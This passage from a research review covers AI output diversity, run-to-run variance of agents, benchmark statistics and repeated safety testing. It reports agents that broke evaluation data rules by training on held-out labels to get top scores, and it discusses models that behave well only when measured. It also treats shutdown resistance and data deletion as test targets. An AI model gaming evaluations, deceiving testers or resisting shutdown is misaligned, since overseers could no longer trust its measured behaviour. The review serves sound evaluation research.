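Jang and colleagues also traced the problem through the training of OLMo 2, an open model. They measured the gap between the requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was 0.24 for the base model and grew at every later stage, reaching 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code did not widen the gap in another model, Qwen2.5, so the increase seems to come from learning to follow instructions.

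Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared how much answers varied in meaning for different versions of the open model Olmo 3. One version first learned to reason from examples written by two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage. Another learned from a broader set of examples. It lost 38% at the first stage and a further 23% when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The two versions ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety, respectively.

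Some of that loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On MBPP, only 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing wrong programs.

The amount of narrowing also differs between models. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and grouped them by similarity. For Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions before assistant training and on 28.5% after it. For the trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the figures were 5.5% and 1.0%. These estimates depend heavily on the grouping method, and a looser measure of similarity raised one of them from 40% to 79%. *Fine-Tuning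 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models instead give answers that are more varied than they should be.

Different models can also share a default. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8, while answers paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

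Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. High similarity scores therefore overstate how often models repeat an idea. Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

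Schaeffer and colleagues also asked each of 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Ten answers drawn at random from this pool would have about a 20% chance of all being about rivers, and someone who checked with another company's model would probably get a river again.

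## Are longer tasks and more capable models less consistent?

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that repeats one wrong guess from an agent that makes a different mistake each time, but statisticians have a standard way to do so. Suppose each run produces a number $r$ and the correct value is $y$. The average squared error over many runs then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-y\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(r)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

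Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i},$$

where the sums run over all questions $i$. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results scatter around the correct answer with no consistent lean.

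On a set of equally weighted pass/fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. If a model passes a single test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The ratio of variance to error for that test is therefore $p$.

The ratio can rise while a model improves. The table illustrates this with three invented models on 100 pass/fail tasks. Each model always passes the tasks not counted in the table.

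| Model | Tasks it always fails | Tasks it passes half the time | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| New | 5 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Newest | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.50 |

The new model varies exactly as much as the old one, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because it makes fewer repeatable mistakes. The newest model varies half as much as either but has the highest error-incoherence of all.

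The original version of the paper called this ratio "incoherence", and that name drew the sharpest criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that readers will take the word in its ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet its "incoherence" is close to 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

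### Longer runs

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge), 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, so the variance combines run-to-run inconsistency with sensitivity to the prompt. For the coding and safety tasks, the variance comes only from repeated runs.

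In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Total error was generally higher on those questions too. Variance is total error multiplied by error-incoherence, so it was generally higher as well.

Failing more often on pass/fail tests doesn't by itself raise error-incoherence, although some readers found the rise unsurprising because harder tasks lead to more random mistakes. If all the tests in a group were equally hard, error-incoherence would equal the success rate and would fall as the tasks got harder, but on SWE-bench it rose.

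A more serious objection, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that length is a proxy for difficulty. To control for this, they also split the runs of each GPQA question and each coding task at the median length and calculated error-incoherence separately for the shorter and longer halves. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although runs in both halves succeeded about equally often.

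Longer runs can have higher error-incoherence without failing more often. Suppose a model's shorter runs always pass test A and always fail test B, while its longer runs pass each test half the time. Both groups pass 50% of the tests, but error-incoherence is 0 for the shorter runs and 0.5 for the longer ones, because it is harder to predict which tests a longer run will fail.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because nobody assigned the run lengths. A model may run longer because it is stuck or because no answer clearly stands out, and either could also make its answers vary. One critic suggested another explanation, that a short argument may be able to make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible.

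Hägele and colleagues also lengthened runs deliberately, by giving the models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA. This slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so a long run is probably more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause. It could still be a useful warning to an overseer, because another run is less likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar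 pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues note in a blog post about the paper that bias and variance both drop as models grow. Their results therefore don't mean that larger models are less consistent in the ordinary sense. But on hard questions, a larger share of the remaining error varies from run to run as models grow. This fits the Princeton finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

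The strength of the rise is disputed. The LessWrong post notes that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments, and it dismisses the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise. Hägele and colleagues themselves call the trend on the hardest questions noisy, and their revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

One author replied that two of the three kinds of evidence show a clear increase, but those two have little to do with agents at work. One is a survey in which a small group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The other is an experiment that trained tiny models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell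 faster than their variance.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The LessWrong post rejects this inference, arguing that the tiny models failed because they could not follow the procedure, which reveals almost nothing about a capable system with a bad goal. It also argues that the paper rules out by assumption models that deceive their developers.

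One author replied that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true only if the test includes situations in which the model acts on its goal. If it behaves well whenever someone is measuring, its few measured errors could all be random. In their first reply, the authors conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. The revised blog post calls the results only "a piece of evidence".

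### Tasks without a single correct answer

For underdetermined tasks, the biggest limitation is that measuring bias requires a correct target. In the disk-space example, the administrator may be equally happy with freeing 92 GB or 64 GB, but a tester who sets the target at 92 GB would count a 64 GB run as an error of 28 GB. If the target were 78 GB, halfway between the two, an agent that alternates between these acceptable results would have no bias and an error-incoherence of 1, as if all its runs were random mistakes.

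An underspecified instruction still has a target, but the person who wrote the instruction may be the only one who knows it. If the archive is the only copy, an agent that deletes it in every run has a large bias and no variance. A tester who doesn't know that the archive matters would measure neither.

Hägele and colleagues had the same problem when they removed the answer options from the safety questions. They no longer had a target to compare the answers with, so they measured only how widely the answers spread. They converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the average squared distance from the mean of the 30 answers. With few exceptions, this spread was larger on questions where the models reasoned for longer.

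This is the study's most direct evidence about open-ended answers, and it suggests that the link between length and variation extends to questions without an answer key. But the spread doesn't show whether any answer was unacceptable, and it can reflect wording as well as substance. It also doesn't detect harmful semantic collapse, where the spread is zero.

### Half-lives and time horizons

The most widely cited measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests agents on software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons describe task difficulty, not how long the agent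 works.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ as its half-life:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

A long task might be a chain of smaller tasks in which failing any one ruins the whole. In that case, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

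The measured gap is wider than that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Both doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days, so the ratio between them did not shrink as models improved.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant risk. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve,

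$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}},$$

in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. The table shows what each value of $\kappa$ implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| | Constant risk ($\kappa=1$) | Falling risk ($\kappa=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% horizon | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
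| 99% horizon | 10 min | 37 s |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's own curve and Ord's new one pass through the same 12-hour point, but they differ on the short tasks where people most expect reliability. METR's curve fits about as well as Ord's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

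Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's figures as of October 2026, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12.0 hours, which is roughly where METR's reliable measurements end. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its calculations. In METR's latest fit, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it would be two to three hours for Opus 4.6.

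METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it released those tasks, METR (2026) noted that the latest models could do most of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart of horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80% figure, according to Metavert. So no good public estimate exists of how reliable the newest agents are on tasks that would take a person several days.

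### Failing more often or varying more

A 50% time horizon, like any average success rate, doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, in METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the failure on METR's tasks is therefore bias, which another attempt wouldn't fix.

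An agent fails more often on longer tasks, but its outcomes vary more only up to a point. If it succeeds with probability $p$, two runs have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Under Ord's constant-risk model, two runs disagree 50% of the time on a task as long as the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. They disagree 12% of the time on a task a tenth as long, and only 3% of the time on a task six times as long, because the agent nearly always fails at that length.

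When a better model raises the horizon from two hours to twelve, two-hour tasks become more predictable, and the most unpredictable tasks are those around twelve hours long. If people respond by assigning longer tasks, they may see as much inconsistency as before, with more work at stake in each run.

Repeated runs also cast doubt on the idea that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The risk can appear to fall when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks. At a single constant risk, it would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 36%, because almost all of those successes come from the easier tasks. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the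 usual horizon curves can't rule out even a risk that rises within each task.

But the chance that several runs all succeed is evidence about this. If risk is constant, four runs of a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a four-hour task. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. The horizon at which four runs all succeed should then be exactly four times shorter than the ordinary one. In METR's data, it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis Zhao cites.

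In Zhao's model, a ratio below four means that the risk rises during a task. Zhao's own estimates also suggest rising risk for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The ratio would also be below four if human time only roughly predicts how hard a task is for an agent, or if something else makes runs of the same task succeed or fail together. Settling the question would require repeated runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

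## How many runs does a performance score need?

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so some of the luck in individual runs cancels out. How many times a tester should repeat the benchmark depends on how small a difference they need to detect, and on whether the score is meant to describe only those tasks or also others like them.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, producing 60,000 trajectories. A typical combination's score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points between runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and a tester who ran the benchmark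 only once could have reported either the best or the worst score.

One agent, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. The difference between the last two figures, 37.4%, is how often five attempts at the same task gave mixed results.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose for all six pairings of model and harness. With the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5, still within the first few percent of the trajectory. The lower temperature also reduced the agent's score in that harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

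### The standard deviation of a score

If an agent succeeds at task $t$ with probability $p_t$, the result of one attempt has variance $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a certain result. If the results on different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The standard deviation of the score on $N$ tasks is therefore

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}{N}.$$

Suppose an agent has an even chance on 250 of 500 tasks and a certain result on the rest. The sum is $250\times0.25=62.5$, and its square root is 7.9 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points. This is close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The assumption that half the tasks are uncertain is also realistic for some agents. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, ran one mid-range model five times and found mixed results on 16 of 32 test scenarios.

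If two agents both have this much noise, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times1.6$, or about 2.3 points. An agent that is truly 2 points better would score lower than the other in about 19% of single-run comparisons.

Averaging $n$ runs of each agent divides the variance by $n$. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\Delta$, and at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good agents. These two requirements contribute the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 to the formula

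$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a 2-point gain in the example, $n$ is 9.8, so the tester needs ten runs of each agent. A 1-point gain takes 40 runs and a 5-point gain takes two.

Smaller benchmarks need more runs. The table still assumes that on half the tasks, the agent is as likely to pass as to fail. Its two smaller benchmark sizes are those of the GAIA and τ-bench task sets in the Princeton reliability study, which ran each task five times.

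| Tasks | Standard deviation of one run's score | Smallest gain detectable with one run of each agent | With five runs of each | Runs of each needed for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 points | 6.3 points | 2.8 points | 10 |
| 165 | 2.8 points | 10.9 points | 4.9 points | 30 |
| 26 | 6.9 points | 27.5 points | 12.3 points | 189 |

In each row, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4,900 attempts per agent, whether the tester spreads them over many tasks or few.

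The models in this experiment are much weaker than today's best, and an agent's score can vary less between runs when it is close to perfect. With a success rate of 95% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed about 1 percentage point. But the gaps between such agents are also small, and detecting a rise from 95% to 96% could take as many as 14 runs of each agent.

The standard deviation in the formula is an estimate. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be from 1.0 to 2.7, so detecting a 2-point gain could take from 5 to 30 runs.

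Many published gains are small by this standard. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on agent evolution, in which a system automatically revises an agent's harness. The median margin was 3.4 points, which would take 5 runs per method to detect on the steadiest of four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point gap would take 33 to 181 runs per method. Each run repeats the whole revision process, so results vary for more reasons than they do across repeated runs of one finished agent.

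### Noise from the choice of tasks

These calculations treat the benchmark's 500 tasks as fixed, so they show whether one agent is better than another on those tasks. People often also want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks. For that purpose the benchmark is only a sample, and a different 500 tasks would have given a different score even if every run were perfectly repeatable.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics of both kinds of noise for language models. If a tester runs each of $N$ randomly chosen tasks $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

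$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac1N\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{choice of tasks}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}}_{\text{repeated runs}}\Big).$$

Adding runs reduces only the last term. In the 500-task example, suppose the agent always passes 125 of the 250 tasks whose results don't vary and always fails the other 125. Both terms then equal 0.125 when $K$ is 1, and the standard deviations in percentage points are as follows.

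| Runs per task | From repeated runs | From the choice of tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.59 |

Repeating a task more than five or ten times barely improves the score as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. A tester who has a fixed budget and wants to generalise should therefore use as many different tasks as possible before repeating any.

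*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Each needs its own error bar. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points in the example. This is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the correct figure is 0.5, and far too small for generalized accuracy, where it is 1.7.

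Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the noise from task choice, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each task and then averaging the differences. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap $\Delta$ is

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' success probabilities, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each agent's average variance between runs of a task. If an agent is better by the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ is 0 and only the noise between runs remains.

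In one of Miller's examples, both models' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 3,630 tasks with one run each, 1,020 with ten runs each, and 727 with no run noise. Miller gives 969 for the last figure because of an arithmetic slip: he uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, but the stated assumptions make it 1/12.

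Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs, or 1/4 in total. At temperature 0, the model should give its likelier answer every time, so it would get each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but it is now all between questions, where repeated runs can't reduce it.

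### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting how the variation divides between tasks and runs. They use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure from psychology and medicine:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. The ICC is 0 if an agent has the same chance of success on every task, like agent A in the earlier comparison of two agents that both score 80%. It is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, like agent B.

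The researchers ran models 64 times on each GAIA question and each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The table shows the results for two models with web search. The last column is calculated from the accuracy $\bar p$ and the ICC, since two runs disagree with probability $2(1-\text{ICC})\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
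|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 15% |
| GAIA, level 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 18% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 12% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

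A higher ICC doesn't always mean a more consistent agent. Mustahsan and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability, and take the increase from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But GPT-5's runs disagreed about twice as often as GPT-4o's on those questions. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its success rate differed little between questions, and even a small amount of variation between runs made up most of the total variance. The researchers also recommend reporting the variance within tasks, which would show that GPT-5's runs varied more.

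The ICC is more useful for planning. Run-to-run noise falls below noise from the choice of tasks once the number of runs per task exceeds $(1-\text{ICC})/\text{ICC}$. That takes three runs for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions and one for GPT-5 on the easiest.

Estimating the ICC can take far more runs than using it. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. Estimates from few runs are too high because the method Mustahsan and colleagues use counts chance differences between the questions' averages as real differences in difficulty. They suggest 8 to 16 runs for easier questions and at least 32 for the hardest.

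An average score can also hide this division within one benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set was about simple data tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their success rates varied more across the table questions.

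### Error bars since 2024

When Miller's paper appeared, developers often published benchmark scores without error bars. The paper recommends repeated runs, paired comparisons, and adjusting the standard error when questions are related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times as large as the unadjusted one.

*evalci* (2026) packages these methods as free software. Its developers reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), however, warn in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if an agent passes all 20 tasks of a benchmark, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the agent could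 easily fail the next task.

Official guidance now recommends repeated runs but doesn't settle how many. In January 2026, NIST requested comments on draft guidelines for testing language models and agents, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and have testers report how results vary on each task.

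NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from an international network of governments that includes the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises running several trials per item, reporting the uncertainty, and choosing the number of trials to suit the budget. It formally excludes tests of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

Practice seems to be improving slowly. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, an undated blog post, reports that its author had begun to see more error bars from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most showed one standard error on each side, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. It also reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. A laboratory can calculate error bars without repeating its runs, because Miller's basic formula requires only one run per task.

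Studies of agents also vary in how many runs they use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2026 study of harnesses, which ran each setting once per task, and another study, which averaged three attempts. By the calculation above, three runs of each agent on 500 tasks would reliably detect only gaps of about 3.6 points or more.

### When the grader is part of the noise

So far, a pass has meant that the agent succeeded. On an open task, a person or an automated grader has to judge whether an unfamiliar result is acceptable, and that judgment can be wrong.

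In the disk-space example, every result is acceptable if a second copy of the archive exists. If the answer key lists only the most common result, which six runs in ten produce, the agent scores 60% instead of 100%. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same result. Suppose it reverses the correct verdict at random in 10% of cases. An agent that truly succeeds with probability $p$ passes with probability $0.1+0.8p$, so a true 2-point difference between two agents appears as 1.6 points. The random verdicts also add noise. In the 500-task example, the number of runs needed to detect the difference rises from 10 to 21. Grading each result three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce that number to 13 if the grader's mistakes are independent. Regrading often takes fewer resources than running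 the agent again, but it doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

NAAIMES recommends comparing an AI grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, and using several graders or scoring guides where possible. Few studies separate the grader's noise from the agent's. Mustahsan and colleagues did not check whether their AI grader was consistent, and they counted technical failures such as timeouts as wrong answers. Their figures for variation between runs therefore include any inconsistency in the grader as well as these failures.

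In the *AgentLens* test, formal checks of whether the agent had completed its task accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score. The rest came from other components, including a judge's ratings of the end result. Those ratings can vary because the work differs or because the judge rates the same work differently, so the judge's noise probably accounts for well under half of the variance.

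Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided most grader noise in their flight-delay experiment by scoring each program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The remaining noise was about one-twentieth of the variation between runs. Even so, distinguishing two agents that used the same model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

A precise score can still miss part of what matters. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the labelled flights reserved for evaluation. The seven highest scores came from these ten runs. Including these runs raised the typical standard deviation between runs by about a quarter. The programs also kept only about a third of their improvement when the researchers tested them on flights from the following year, which more runs on the original flights would not have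 revealed.

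## Can tests of safety and character be trusted when behaviour varies?

More runs make an average score more precise, but people who test safety and character often want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an agent will delete data it should keep or resist shutdown. A single run can mislead them. An agent that deletes the only copy of an archive in one run out of ten passes a single test 90% of the time. If two testers each run it once, they reach opposite verdicts 18% of the time, although neither has made a mistake.

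A disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way, is therefore a rate, and the rate holds only under stated conditions. Let $p(c)$ be the chance of the behaviour under conditions $c$, which include the instruction, the tools, the harness and the temperature. If a share $w(c)$ of the agent's runs take place under those conditions, its overall rate is

$$R=\sum_c w(c)\,p(c).$$

As with success rates, an agent can have the same overall rate of misbehaviour whether it misbehaves occasionally on every task or constantly on a few. Repeating any one task will eventually expose occasional misbehaviour, but finding the few tasks where it always misbehaves requires trying more tasks.

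### Refusals that flip

Refusal is the easiest disposition to test repeatedly, because a tester can send the same harmful request many times and count the refusals. Larsen (2026) did this in *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025, using 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) each answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

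A request "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label. When only replies at the same temperature were compared, an average of 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. At 1.0, the rate ranged from 12.6% for Gemma to 23.6% for Llama.

Many flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 replies, 24.9% of requests flipped. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. In a separate analysis of Llama, flips were concentrated where the rule is unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed with each other for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

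Larsen also estimates that judging each request by a single reply misclassifies about 7.6% of requests. That figure covers only Llama and combines all four temperatures. The error rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 alone and 9.7% at temperature 1.0 alone.

"Misclassifies" here means that the reply's label differs from the most common label, which is an odd standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the one reply that complied counts as the error, even though it is the one a safety tester most needs to know about. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request and a vote in high-stakes cases, but more votes would hide the harmful reply more reliably. The tester should report the compliance rate, which is 5% in this example.

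Flip rates also depend on the number of replies sampled per request. A request with a 5% compliance rate flips in 23% of tests with five replies and in 64% of tests with twenty, so flip rates from studies that sample different numbers of replies per request aren't comparable.

### Newer models and agents

Larsen tested small models from 2024 and 2025. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found a similar effect of temperature in newer small models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. The researchers sampled ten replies to each request that a model had refused at temperature 0. As the temperature rose, more of these requests got at least one coherent reply that didn't refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent commercial models by repeating harmless requests that a model had refused once. When the researchers asked four more times, most refusals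 held, but a meaningful share did not.

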